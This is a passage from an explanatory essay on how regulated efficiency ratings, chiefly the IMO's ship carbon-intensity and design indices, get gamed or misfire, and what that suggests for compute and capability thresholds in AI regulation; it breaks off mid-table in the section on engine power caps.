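# How regulated efficiency ratings get gamed and what that implies for AI capability thresholds

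## Ratings, thresholds and the ways a measure can be gamed

An efficiency rating is an official figure for the energy a machine uses, or the pollution it causes, per unit of useful work. Governments and international bodies require these ratings for ships, cars, buildings and household appliances, and often use them to set taxes, assign certificate grades or ban sales. In the past few years, lawmakers have started to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in a similar way. They choose a measure of an AI model, most often the amount of computation used to train it, and put extra duties on developers whose models exceed a set value.

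In both fields the number is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in a rule in place of the outcome the regulator wants to affect. That outcome might be less carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, or a lower chance that an AI model helps somebody build a weapon. A firm can sometimes improve its number without changing the outcome, or while making the outcome worse. A proxy can also fail when nobody has tried to influence it, which requires a different remedy.

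### Why regulators use proxies

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, wants the world's fleet to emit at least 40% less carbon dioxide per unit of transport work (cargo multiplied by distance) in 2030 than in 2008. To judge directly how much one bulk carrier (a ship for loose cargo such as grain or iron ore) contributes to this target, an inspector would need to know what it carried on every voyage and what another ship would have emitted doing the same job in the same weather. The IMO instead uses measures that an inspector can check against the ship's technical papers and fuel records.

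The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has three efficiency measures for ships. The Energy Efficiency Design Index (EEDI) estimates how much carbon dioxide a new ship will emit per unit of capacity and distance, based on its design. The Energy Efficiency Existing Ship Index (EEXI) applies a similar one-off design standard to ships already in service. The Carbon Intensity Indicator (CII) is a yearly grade from A to E, based on the carbon dioxide a ship emitted per unit of capacity and distance sailed. A ship that gets an E, or a D three years in a row, must submit a plan for returning to at least a C, according to the IMO's FAQ page *EEXI and CII*.

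Timing adds to the difficulty with AI models. A regulator may want to know whether a model could help an attacker cause mass casualties, but nobody can test a model before it exists, and its effects on the public appear only after release. Before training, the developer knows roughly how much computation it will need, because it has to budget for it. This computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, the format computers usually use for numbers that are not whole. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model or its developer faces extra legal duties. The EU's threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations.

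*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives four reasons for using this proxy. More training computation has tended to produce more capable models. Developers can estimate the figure before development begins. Outsiders, such as companies that rent out computing power, might be able to check it without seeing trade secrets. Training computation also tracks cost, so the duties fall on the developers with the most money. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that an early figure matters because a regulator can hardly expect a developer to have followed rules about training data if the developer learns only after release that the rules applied.

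A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which extra safeguards or duties should begin. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research group that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine of twelve companies' safety policies. One of Anthropic's is the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people who have only a basic technical education. That describes what people fear far better than a count of operations does. But somebody still has to decide whether a model has reached the threshold, and the evidence usually includes test scores. A score used to make that decision is a benchmark trigger, which is itself a proxy.

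Regulators face a trade-off between measuring something well and measuring the right thing. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), they can measure training compute reliably, but it may be a poor guide to risk, while figures on how people use a model after release may reflect risk well but are hard to collect. The paper also found no consensus among researchers on compute thresholds. Some favour them if regulators implement them well, some would avoid them, and others would accept them only alongside a measure more closely tied to risk.

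### Goodhart's law

Targets in the English public health system assumed that a part can stand for the whole and that problems of measurement and gaming do not matter, according to *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006). The problem that follows when these assumptions fail is usually called Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know a later wording, popularised by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

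Neither sentence explains how the collapse happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In its basic set-up, a regulator cares about a goal, G, but can observe only a proxy, M, and accepts whatever scores at or above a cutoff on M.

The regressional variant arises from noise alone. Suppose M equals G plus a random error. Anything with a very high M probably has a high G, but probably also a lucky error, so its G will be lower than its M suggests. If the goal and the error follow bell curves of equal width, candidates who score 20 points above the mean on M will average only 10 points above the mean on G. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, illustrates this with basketball. Height helps, but a random seven-footer would probably lose to the best player at the time, who was 6 feet 3 inches tall. This effect occurs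 with every inexact measure. It is also the mildest of the four, since picking the highest score is still the best option available.

In the extremal variant, selection pushes a measure to values so extreme that its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play.

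The causal variant arises when the regulator's action changes the relationship. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a planner uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. If the planner builds enough windmills in one area, they slow the wind and the model becomes inaccurate there.

In the adversarial variant, somebody else with different goals distorts the measure. The standard story, which may be a legend, comes from colonial India, where British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to kill them and collect it. This variant matters most for regulation because regulated firms know the rule and have money at stake. The social scientist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more heavily officials rely on a social statistic, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it.

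How severe Goodhart's law is depends on how a measure's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a model in which the measure M equals the goal G plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the law appears only in a very weak form. But if enormous errors are more common than enormous values of G, a top score is more likely to reflect a huge error than real merit, and among the very highest scorers a higher M goes with a lower G. A later paper, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), also allows for a benign case. Goodhart's law is therefore a tendency, and whether it affects a given proxy has to be established with evidence.

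### Improvement, gaming, misfit, drift and fraud

When a ship's grade or a model's score changes, or fails to match what people see, there are five possible explanations.

In the good case, a rating improves because the outcome it measures improves. When a shipowner cleans the hull, for example, drag falls and the ship burns less fuel on the same voyage.

Gaming means lawfully improving the measured quantity in a way that does not improve, or that harms, the intended outcome. Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, an article on the lines that tax laws draw, gives an example from Chile. When the government taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, a panel truck with glass windows instead of panels and upholstered seats in the back soon came on the market. People could then lawfully drive something very like a car at the tax rate for a truck.

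Misfit occurs when a proxy is wrong even though nobody is trying to influence it. A ship waiting at anchor burns fuel without covering any distance, so its CII gets worse, even when the owner had no say in the wait. Thommessen's *Carbon Intensity Indicator (CII)*, a law firm's guide, lists the unfair treatment of idle ships among the shipping industry's complaints. In AI, *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that a single compute threshold misses harmful systems below it and catches large ones that have nothing to do with weapons.

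Drift occurs when a proxy loses its link to the outcome over time because technology or practice changes. Better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats as a structural threat to compute-based rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that the way developers get results has changed. Early rules focused on pre-training, the first and once dominant stage of building a language model. Developers have since come to rely more on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from rewards, and on the computation a model uses while answering. Adopting these methods is gaming if the developer does it to stay under a threshold, but not if the developer does it because they work better, and the two cases can look the same from outside.

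Fraud involves breaking the rules or faking the number. Under pressure to meet very ambitious sales targets, employees of the bank Wells Fargo created millions of customer accounts (IBM Center for The Business of Government, 2019). The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law covers both gaming and fraud. Garrabrant's example is aspiring basketball professionals who lie about their height, which is fraud. The cobra breeders, however, if they existed, may have kept to the terms of the offer.

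It matters whether a problem is fraud, gaming, drift or misfit because each needs a different remedy. Inspectors and penalties can reduce fraud, but they don't prevent gaming, because the firm has broken no rule. The regulator has to rewrite the rule instead. Drift requires regular updates, while misfit requires a better measure or exceptions, though each exception gives firms something new to game.

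### Ratios, levels, notches and bunching

A rule is easier to game if it measures a ratio when the outcome depends on an absolute level, or if it attaches a large consequence to a single point on the scale. An invented example shows both problems.

Suppose a city charges the owner of a delivery van €1,000 a year if the van averages more than 9.0 litres of fuel per 100 kilometres. The charge depends on a ratio, fuel divided by distance, while the van's carbon dioxide emissions depend on a level, the total fuel burned. One van covers 100 kilometres of stop-and-go deliveries every working day and burns 9.1 litres. On the motorway it would burn 6 litres per 100 kilometres. If the driver adds an empty motorway trip of three and a third kilometres a day, the van burns an extra 0.2 litres and its average falls to exactly 9.0. Over 250 working days, the detour burns an extra 50 litres, which increases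 emissions and costs €100 at €2 a litre, but the owner avoids the €1,000 charge.

The 9.0 threshold is a notch, a point on a scale where duties or rewards jump, so a tiny change in the measure has a large consequence. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) distinguishes notches from kinks, where only the slope of the duty or reward changes. A charge that rose gradually from zero at 9.0 would be a kink, and the owner of the 9.1-litre van would owe so little that the detour would hardly be worthwhile.

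The notch gives many other owners a reason to act. A van that starts at 9.5 litres needs about 17 extra kilometres a day and €500 of fuel a year, half the charge. At 10.0 litres the extra fuel costs €1,000, the same as the charge, and owners of vans that use more than that do better to pay the charge. If every owner did these sums and ignored the driver's time, the city's records would show a cluster of vans at 9.0, almost none between 9.0 and 10.0, and the usual spread above that. Economists call such a cluster bunching, meaning an unusual number of products or firms just on the favourable side of a notch. Bunching would be evidence that owners had actually responded to the notch, whereas the sums alone establish only that gaming would save them money.

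Real notches can be just as abrupt. Slemrod describes an American tax credit for retirement savings under which a married couple with an income of $30,000 could claim 50% of up to $2,000 in deposits, while a couple with $30,001 could claim 20%. One more dollar of income could cost a couple $600. In Jerusalem in 2010, the property tax in one zone was 40.68 shekels per square metre for flats of up to 120 square metres and 54.70 for larger flats, and the higher rate applied to the whole floor area. Slemrod repeats an anecdote that some people bought two adjacent flats below the limit and knocked down the wall between them.

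Other notches depend on a product's category rather than a quantity, as with the Chilean trucks, and these encourage manufacturers to redesign products to fit a favored category. Indonesia's tax preference for motorcycles led to a motorcycle with three wheels and long benches at the back for up to eight passengers.

A compute threshold is also a notch, and so is each boundary between a ship's grades if money or duties depend on it. The California report points out that most risks vary continuously while thresholds are discrete. Slemrod's analysis finds that notches leave society worse off than smoother schedules unless they are cheaper to administer or easier for people to notice. Those advantages matter to an agency with few staff, and they may explain why notches are so common.

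Bunching is limited as evidence because it doesn't show how people reached the threshold. Slemrod cites research that found a good deal of it around the savings-credit notches, especially among people with business income, who have more discretion over what they report. In an earlier study of American tax tables, he interpreted bunching as a symptom of evasion, which is fraud in the terms used here. Similarly, the city with the vans could infer from a pile at 9.0 that owners cared about the charge, but not what they had done about it. Some might have sent the driver round the motorway, others pumped up the tyres, and a few altered the fuel log. To find out, the city would have to look at something the rule does not measure, such as the total fuel bought for the vans.

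## How a ship can earn a better carbon rating by emitting more

The CII works much like the invented charge on delivery vans. It divides emissions by distance and converts the result into letter grades, which create a row of notches. A shipowner can therefore improve a ship's rating as the van's owner did, by adding miles that burn little fuel. The ship's formula also multiplies distance by the weight the ship could carry, so a thousand miles empty count as much as a thousand miles fully loaded.

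### From fuel records to a letter grade

At the end of each calendar year, a ship's operator adds up the fuel the ship burned at sea, in port and at anchor, and converts it to carbon dioxide. A tonne of ordinary fuel oil produces about 3.1 tonnes of CO2. The operator then divides the total by the ship's capacity and by the distance it sailed:

CII = CO2 emitted ÷ (capacity × distance)

For most cargo ships the capacity is the deadweight, and the result is in grams of CO2 per tonne-mile. (Miles at sea are nautical miles, of 1.852 kilometres.)

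Large ships emit less per tonne-mile than small ones, so the IMO fitted a curve, the reference line, to the 2019 figures for each type of ship instead of setting one limit for all of them. For tankers, its guidelines set the line at 5,247 multiplied by the deadweight to the power of −0.610, which gives 7.14 g per tonne-mile for a tanker of 50,000 tonnes deadweight.

The required value then falls below the reference line by a larger percentage each year. That percentage grew by one point a year from 2020 to 2022 and grows by two points a year from 2023 to 2026, when it reaches 11%, according to *Key drivers of the CII rating system* (2024), a submission to the IMO by the International Chamber of Shipping, a shipowners' association. It then rises from 13.625% in 2027 to 21.5% in 2030, according to *IMO MEPC 83*, a summary by DNV, a company that inspects and certifies ships.

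A ship's grade depends on how its score compares with the required value for that year. For tankers, an A means a score of at most 82% of the required value, a B at most 93%, a C at most 108% and a D at most 128%. Anything higher is an E. Other ship types have slightly different percentages. For a 50,000-deadweight tanker, the limits work out as follows, in grams per tonne-mile:

| Grade | 2023 | 2026 | 2030 |
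|---|---|---|---|
| A | up to 5.56 | up to 5.21 | up to 4.59 |
| B | up to 6.31 | up to 5.91 | up to 5.21 |
| C | up to 7.32 | up to 6.86 | up to 6.05 |
| D | up to 8.68 | up to 8.13 | up to 7.17 |
| E | above 8.68 | above 8.13 | above 7.17 |

The 2030 column assumes that the IMO keeps the present boundaries. The IMO may change them, since it has begun the second phase of its CII review (DNV, 2026).

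If a ship has a poor grade, the rules require little of its owner beyond the corrective plan for one E or three Ds in a row. In a study included in ICS's submission, d'Amico Società di Navigazione, an Italian company that runs tankers and bulk carriers, argues that owners have no direct incentive to reach an A or a B, and that weak enforcement gives them almost no reason to leave D or E. Any stronger pressure has to be commercial, for example from customers who prefer to hire ships with good grades.

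Owners can improve a ship's score in several ordinary ways, but some help less than one might expect. D'Amico calculated that propeller fins and more efficient fuel nozzles would lower the score of one of its 50,000-deadweight tankers from 6.09 to 5.87, or 3.6%, enough to keep its grade for a year or two as the limits tightened.

Biofuel can improve the score more. For a smaller tanker rated D, d'Amico calculated that replacing its main fuel with a blend containing 30% biofuel from palm oil waste would lower the score from 8.23 to 7.28, which earns a C. The ship would burn slightly more fuel, because the blend holds less energy per tonne, and d'Amico estimated it would emit 0.7% more CO2. The score improves anyway because the IMO lets owners use a lower emission factor for certified biofuels, based on emissions over the fuel's life cycle. If the certificate is accurate, the switch reduces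 life-cycle emissions even though the ship itself emits more CO2.

### Why the IMO counts capacity instead of cargo

The IMO had two main candidates for the formula. The Annual Efficiency Ratio (AER) multiplies a ship's deadweight by all the miles it sailed. The Energy Efficiency Operational Indicator (EEOI) multiplies the cargo on board by the miles the cargo travelled. The IMO chose the AER. Delegates understood they were choosing a stand-in for transport work. According to a working group's report for the IMO (2021), they discussed the formula, "especially the proxies for transport work".

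The main obstacle to using the EEOI was a lack of cargo data. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, explained in *Choose wisely*, a post published shortly before the choice in 2021, that the IMO already collected everything it needed to calculate the AER for ships above 5,000 gross tonnes but did not collect cargo figures. Changing the reporting rules could have taken years, and member states might never have agreed.

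Shipowners were part of the reason. Lin (2023), in *Shipowners urged to enhance data transparency for better IMO rules*, reported that they had been willing to give the IMO capacity figures but not cargo figures, citing commercial confidentiality. Yet the European Union already required cargo data under its own reporting system and published the results, so the difficulty seems to have been more political than technical.

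Another argument for the AER was that it would be stricter. Between 2008 and 2018, ships had cut their carbon intensity by 32% as measured by the EEOI but only 22% by the AER, so the EEOI put them closer to the IMO's 40% target for 2030. The ICCT estimated that meeting the target would let emissions grow by 22% between 2018 and 2030 if the IMO used the EEOI, and by about 5% if it used the AER. With no new policy, the expected growth was 16%. However, this is an argument about the size of the cut, since the IMO could have chosen the EEOI and set a higher percentage.

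A fairer objection to the EEOI concerns ballast voyages. A tanker that takes crude oil from an exporting region often has nothing to carry on the way back. The EEOI counts the fuel for the return trip against the ship but gives it no credit for the miles. ICS complains that the AER favours ships sailing in ballast and that the EEOI penalises them severely, and it considers neither appropriate.

In March 2023, two months after the ratings took effect, a DNV vice president told an industry forum that the rules might encourage ships to sail without cargo. Nishant Dhyani of the shipping company Swire agreed that doing so would earn a ship a very good CII, but added that "ships are there to transport the cargo, not to get good CII". Lin reports that he asked owners to share their cargo details so that the IMO could set better benchmarks.

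### The arithmetic of an extra leg

Suppose that a ship emits M tonnes of CO2 in a year while sailing D miles, and that its capacity is C. Its CII is M ÷ (C × D). The owner now adds a leg of d miles, on which the ship emits m tonnes. The new CII is (M + m) ÷ (C × (D + d)), which is lower than the old one whenever

(M + m) × D < M × (D + d).

Multiplying out both sides and removing M × D from each leaves m × D < M × d, or

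m ÷ d < M ÷ D.

An extra leg therefore improves the score whenever its emissions per mile are below the ship's average for the year. The ship's capacity cancels out of this comparison, and the formula doesn't include the cargo actually carried.

An extra voyage improves a ship's score if it emits less CO2 per mile than the ship's yearly average. This is easy to achieve because the average includes fuel burned while the ship wasn't moving. According to D'Amico's figures, one of its tankers burns 25.7 tonnes of fuel a day at 14 knots, which is about 0.24 tonnes of CO2 per mile. If the ship sails for only 85 days in the year and spends the rest in port, it averages 0.42 tonnes per mile. If it sails for 285 days, it averages 0.25. Both averages are above 0.24, so an extra voyage at normal speed would improve the score, and a slow voyage with empty holds would improve it more.

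Suppose a tanker of 50,000 deadweight tonnes sails 40,000 miles in a year and emits 12,000 tonnes of CO2, or 0.30 tonnes per mile. Its CII is 6.0 g per tonne-mile. The owner then sends it on 5,000 slow, empty miles, which add 900 tonnes, or 0.18 tonnes per mile. Its totals are now 12,900 tonnes and 45,000 miles, which give a CII of 5.73 g. Emissions have risen by 7.5%, but the score has improved by 4.4%, which in 2026 would move the ship from a C to a B.

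The 4.4% is more than d'Amico expected from the propeller fins and new nozzles together.

This comparison leaves out what the ship would have done otherwise. Sailing 5,000 miles at 12 knots takes a little over 17 days. If the ship had spent that time at anchor instead, it would have burned fuel to run its generators, so the owner should subtract those emissions. D'Amico's tanker burns 5.9 tonnes of fuel a day in port, which emits about 18 tonnes of CO2, or roughly 320 tonnes over 17 days. The net addition is therefore 580 tonnes instead of 900. Emissions then rise by only 4.8%, and the score falls further, to 5.59 g, an improvement of 6.8%. The port figure includes power for loading and unloading, so a ship that only waits would probably burn less, and the true score would then be between 5.59 and 5.73 g.

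The owner could change the grade with about 1,600 of the 5,000 empty miles, enough to reach 5.91 g, the boundary between B and C for this ship in 2026. Sailing them would take less than six days and burn about 90 tonnes of fuel, which would cost some $50,000 at an assumed price of $550 a tonne.

Whether an owner would pay that depends on what the better grade is worth and what else the ship could do. If cargo is available, the owner would earn more by carrying it, so sailing empty is tempting mainly when the ship would otherwise wait. Slowing down is also a cheaper first step, since it saves fuel, but it doesn't always work. D'Amico found that cutting its tanker's speed from 14 to 13 knots would improve the grade only if the ship's sailing days per year fell within one of three ranges: roughly 110 to 125, 137 to 162 or 173 to 215.

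### Proofs and a simulated fleet

Before the IMO had settled on a formula, Wang, Psaraftis and Qi (2021) proved in *Paradox of international maritime organization's carbon intensity indicator* that, at least in theory, a limit on a ship's yearly CII may increase its emissions whichever candidate formula was chosen.

Changing the formula doesn't remove the problem, because the score is still a ratio. Suppose a ship emits M tonnes and the denominator is W, which could be capacity times distance, cargo times distance, distance alone or hours under way. An extra activity that adds m tonnes to the emissions and w to the denominator improves the score whenever m ÷ w is lower than M ÷ W, even though emissions rise by m. The choice of formula only determines which extra activities improve the score.

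An empty leg raises a ship's EEOI because it adds emissions and no tonne-miles, but a detour with cargo on board can lower it. Suppose the tanker in the earlier example carries 40,000 tonnes of cargo on half of its 40,000 miles, which gives it 800 million tonne-miles and an EEOI of 15 g per tonne-mile. If it takes a 1,000-mile detour while loaded and emits another 300 tonnes, it adds 40 million tonne-miles. Its emissions rise by 2.5% and its EEOI falls by 2.4% to 14.6 g, although the same cargo arrives at the same port.

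The two formulas differ more in practice than this suggests. A customer waiting for cargo would notice if a loaded ship took a detour of three or four days, but nobody is waiting for an empty ship. A proof that emissions may rise also doesn't show how often they would, and Wang and colleagues called for more elaborate models combined with real data.

*Dynamic Carbon Intensity Indicator (CII) Management in Stochastic Tramp Shipping Market* (Cheng, Cheng and Bai, 2025) contains one such model, though without the real data. Tramp ships go wherever there is cargo instead of following a timetable, so their owners have many choices about where to send them. An appendix gives a proof for one ship, which accounts for the fuel saved by spending less time in port. The ship has a fixed amount of cargo to carry and already sails at its lowest speed, so it can't comply with a tighter limit by slowing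 down. It burns less fuel per mile empty than loaded, but more fuel sailing empty than staying in port for the same time. If the IMO lowers the limit, but not below the emissions rate of continuous empty sailing, the ship can always comply by spending fewer days in port and sailing more miles empty, which always increases its total emissions.

For their main analysis, Cheng and colleagues simulated a company with 15 ships and five trade lanes, planning from the start of May to the end of the year. The program chose each ship's routes, cargoes and speeds to maximize profit. The company had to fulfil three contracts and could also take cargo from the spot market, where customers hire ships for single jobs. Conditions were known in advance for the first four months. The remaining months had 13 scenarios, in which fuel prices, demand and freight rates stayed the same or moved up or down by 20%.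 A ship with nothing to carry could wait in port or sail empty. Every ship had to meet the CII limit in every scenario.

They compared a lenient limit of 11.8 g per tonne-mile, the upper edge of a D rating for the bulk carrier in an IMO example, with a strict limit of 8.6 g, the upper edge of an A. Under the strict limit, some ships slowed down and others sailed extra miles empty. Total emissions rose from about 900,000 to 1 million tonnes, although the fleet delivered the same amount of cargo. A $6.6 million profit became a $2.1 million loss, partly because sailing empty costs much more than staying in port.

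The simulation also included limits based on cargo. With a limit of 11.8 g, emissions were about the same as under the lenient capacity-based limit, and profit was $4.7 million. No plan could meet a limit of 8.6 g, so the simulation does not show whether a strict cargo-based rule would have reduced emissions.

The model's greatest weakness is that it treats the CII as a hard constraint. Its ships must meet the limit even if the company loses money, whereas a real owner who misses it may have to write a plan. The strict case also requires all 15 ships to earn an A, which no actual rule requires. An owner who could save several million dollars by accepting a C would presumably do so. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that real rules often permit moderate violations with penalties, and suggest that later models include the cost of those penalties.

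Other choices affect the size of the result. The researchers had no company data, so they generated the figures, using earlier studies as a guide. They gave the fleet more capacity than the market needed, so it could deliver all the cargo under either limit and ships had idle time to fill with empty miles. Ships would have less idle time in a busy market. The "profit" leaves out income from the contracts, so the loss doesn't mean the company as a whole would lose money, and the fall of $8.7 million is more informative than the fact that the figure is negative. The emissions come to about 60,000 tonnes per ship, more than twice what d'Amico calculated for its tanker in the busiest year, although some of the simulated ships may be larger.

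The direction of the result is more certain than its size, because it follows from the same arithmetic as the single extra leg. In a further test, the effect grew as the limit tightened and shrank when the ships emitted less per mile, since a cleaner ship starts closer to the limit. The incentive is therefore strongest for owners of the dirtiest ships, whose empty miles do the most harm.

### Identical tankers with different grades

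The CII can also produce strange ratings when nobody is trying to influence it. D'Amico compared seven sister tankers that one shipbuilding group built between 2014 and 2017. They had the same hull, engine and propeller, and the same company managed them all, but their grades in the first ten months of 2023 ranged from A to D.

Most of the difference came from the work the ships happened to get. Tanker 3, rated D, spent 175 days in port or at anchor, while tanker 6, rated A, spent 101 days there and sailed 53,316 miles. Speed also mattered. Tanker 4 spent 195 days in port, more than tanker 3, but averaged only 11.4 knots and got a better score. Tanker 7 earned an A despite 145 days in port, which d'Amico attributes to it sailing fewer miles with cargo and so burning less fuel. It got the same grade as its A-rated sister ships even though it did less useful work.

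To isolate the effect of time at sea, d'Amico calculated the score of tanker 3 at a constant 14 knots while changing only the number of sailing days. A selection of the results, with the grades for 2023, follows:

| Days at sea | Miles | CO2 (tonnes) | CII (g per tonne-mile) | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 28,560 | 11,927 | 8.35 | D |
| 125 | 42,000 | 14,400 | 6.86 | C |
| 185 | 62,160 | 18,110 | 5.83 | B |
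| 285 | 95,760 | 24,292 | 5.07 | A |

Between the first row and the last, emissions double but distance more than triples. If the ship carries cargo in the usual way, it is moving goods with less CO2 per tonne-mile, which an intensity measure is supposed to reflect. ICS is therefore too quick to present it as perverse that the highest emissions go with the best grade. The ship's efficiency at sea is identical in all four rows, and the better complaint is that customers and ports determine much of the grade, even though it is given to the ship and the duties fall on the owner.

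This is misfit, and it can help owners as well as hurt them. An owner with a contract for long voyages gets a better grade without doing anything to earn it. In d'Amico's projections for its fleet, the smaller tankers that make many short trips mostly got a D or E, while the larger ones on long hauls mostly got between A and C.

Other fleets show the same pattern. *The impact of short voyages and waiting time on CII rating* (Bahamas et al., 2022), a submission by two governments and five industry associations, describes nine identical tankers. One scored poorly because it spent 192 days of 2020 at anchor between jobs, while another earned a B on long runs from Texas to Philadelphia. The submission also cites an analysis of 700 container ships in which waiting in port would lower 86 of them by a grade.

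Shipowners and their associations produced all of this evidence, and they want a more lenient formula. Their explanation of the grades is still convincing, because comparing sister ships under one manager rules out most other explanations. It is less clear whether the IMO should therefore leave waiting time out of the rating, since ships burn fuel while they wait and somebody needs a reason to shorten the queue. Bahamas et al. report that the coordinators of an IMO group rejected 13 of 23 proposed corrections and adjustments, including those for waiting time and short voyages.

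In *The carbon battle*, Schroeder, who manages the chemical shipping company Stolt Tankers, compares two voyages by its 22,000-deadweight class. A trip from Houston to Mexico took six days in port and four at sea, burned 210 tonnes of fuel and would have earned an E rating. A trip from the United States to the Mediterranean took 13 days in port and 21 at sea, burned 608 tonnes and would have earned a D.

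The longer trip burned almost three times as much fuel and got the better grade. As with d'Amico's table, the totals alone prove little, since the ship also went much further. If it sailed at about 13 knots on both trips, it would score roughly 24 g per tonne-mile on the short trip and 13 g on the long one, so the short trip would be far more carbon-intensive. But cargo for a chemical plant in Mexico has to go to Mexico, not Italy. A grade that depends on the customer's location doesn't help the owner decide how to run the ship, though it does give the owner a reason to prefer distant customers. According to Schroeder, ships that avoid the Red Sea also get better grades for their longer voyages. However, Energy Global, a trade magazine, calculated that a gas tanker's carbon intensity would rise by 17% if it sped up to make up the lost time.

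### Swapping ships between routes

If long routes improve a ship's grade and short ones worsen it, a company can game the rating by putting its worst-graded ships on the long routes. Schroeder explains that Stolt normally does the opposite. It places its older ships, which burn more fuel, in trades with long port stays, where they sail less and their emissions are "somewhat contained". To improve their grades, it would have to send them on longer voyages with long ballast legs and use its efficient ships for the trades with more port time. An efficient ship might then drop from an A to a B, which she considers acceptable.

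An invented example shows what such a swap does to emissions. A company has two tankers of 50,000 deadweight. Both cover 300 miles a day at sea and emit 20 tonnes of CO2 a day in port. At sea the old ship emits 90 tonnes a day and the new one 60. One route needs 250 days at sea a year and the other 120. The grades are those for 2026:

| Arrangement | Ship and route | CO2 (tonnes) | CII (g per tonne-mile) | Grade |
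|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | Old ship, short route | 15,700 | 8.72 | E |
| Before the swap | New ship, long route | 17,300 | 4.61 | A |
| After the swap | Old ship, long route | 24,800 | 6.61 | C |
| After the swap | New ship, short route | 12,100 | 6.72 | C |

The two ships do the same total work in both arrangements. Before the swap, they emit 33,000 tonnes and the owner has to write a corrective plan for the old ship. After the swap, they emit 36,900 tonnes, 12% more, and both are rated C. The average of their two scores is 6.67 g either way. It counts each ship once, however far the ship sails, so it doesn't reflect that the dirtier ship now does most of the sailing.

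Unlike the extra leg, the swap requires no pointless voyage. Every trip carries cargo for a paying customer, and the company could give many commercial reasons for its choice of ship. The swap would be gaming if the company made it to improve the grades, but if a customer had asked for a particular ship, the old tanker's better grade would be misfit.

Ballast voyages raise the same difficulty. Ships have always sailed empty to reach their next cargo, and annual totals of miles and fuel don't show why a ship made a particular voyage. An inspector would at least need to know when the ship was empty, how long it had been without work, and whether it then went towards a likely cargo.

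Schroeder says Stolt would have to make the swap to improve its older ships' grades, but she does not say that it has done so. Her account is good evidence that owners understand the incentive, but it is not a documented case of gaming, and neither are the proofs or the simulated fleet.

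## Design standards met by capping engine power that ships were not using

The CII grades a ship on a year of voyages, so an owner can change the grade by adding miles. The EEXI is a one-off test of the ship's design at a single engine setting, and most owners passed it by capping the engine's power. Since most ships already sailed on less power than the cap allowed, their EEXI scores could fall by a fifth with little change in emissions.

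### The formula and the cap

In simplified form, the index is:

EEXI = CO2 emitted per hour at the reference power ÷ (capacity × reference speed)

The reference power is normally 75% of the main engine's maximum continuous power, and the reference speed is the loaded ship's speed in calm water at that power. The result is in grams per tonne-mile, as for the CII. Most cargo ships again use their deadweight as capacity, but container ships use only 70% of it. The full formula also adds emissions from the auxiliary engines, which generate electricity, subtracts a credit for some energy-saving equipment, and applies correction factors for certain kinds of ship. The EEDI uses essentially the same formula.

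To set the limits, the IMO drew a reference line through the scores of ships built between 1999 and 2008. The EEXI limit is 20% below the line for most tankers and bulk carriers, and 20% to 50% below it for most container ships, depending on size. For a tanker of 50,000 deadweight tonnes, the line is at 6.2 g per tonne-mile and the limit is about 5.0.

Owners could have met the limit with better propellers or other equipment, but they had little time. The IMO settled the rules in June 2021, and they took effect in January 2023. According to *The role of energy efficiency regulations* (2023) by Zero Carbon Shipping, a research centre that works with shipping companies, only ships that already had work planned could install such equipment in that time. The vast majority of ships used power limitation instead.

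On an older engine, this means a mechanical stop screw, sealed with wire, that restricts the fuel supply. On an electronically controlled engine, software does the same job. Owners can also limit the power at the propeller shaft, using sensors that measure the shaft's torque and speed. The engine can still produce its original power, but the power above the cap is reserved for emergencies.

A ship in a storm may need that reserve to hold its course, so the crew must be able to lift the cap. The IMO's *2021 Guidelines on the shaft / engine power limitation system to comply* (2021) let the captain or the officer on watch override it to keep the ship safe or save lives, for example in ice, during a rescue or to escape pirates. The crew must record the time, position and reason, and report each use to the authorities. Using the reserve just to arrive earlier would be fraud rather than gaming,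 because it breaks these terms.

### How a 20% better score leaves the fuel bill unchanged

The power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so sailing 10% slower takes about 27% less power. A cap therefore lowers the top of the formula by much more than the bottom. If P is the reference power, hourly emissions vary with P and speed varies with the cube root of P:

EEXI ∝ P ÷ P<sup>1/3</sup> = P<sup>2/3</sup>

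To lower the index by 20%, the owner has to multiply the reference power P by 0.8<sup>3/2</sup>, or 0.716, which is a cut of about 28%. The cube root only approximates the physics, but the IMO's calculation guidelines use it to estimate the reference speed of older ships that have no suitable test results.

The guidelines assess a capped engine at 83% of its cap or 75% of its original maximum, whichever is lower. The percentage is higher for a capped engine because its emergency margin lies above the cap, so the ship can run closer to the cap in normal service. In this case the new reference power is 0.716 × 75%, or 53.7% of the original maximum. Dividing by 0.83 gives a cap of 64.7%. (A cap above about 90% of the original maximum wouldn't improve the score at all, since 83% of 90% is already 75%.)

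The table applies this to an invented tanker of 50,000 deadweight that normally sails at 12 knots. It covers the main engine only.

| | Before the cap | After the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum power in normal use | 10,000 kW | 6,470 kW |
| Reference power | 7,500 kW | 5,370 kW |
| Reference speed | 14.0 knots | 12.5 knots |
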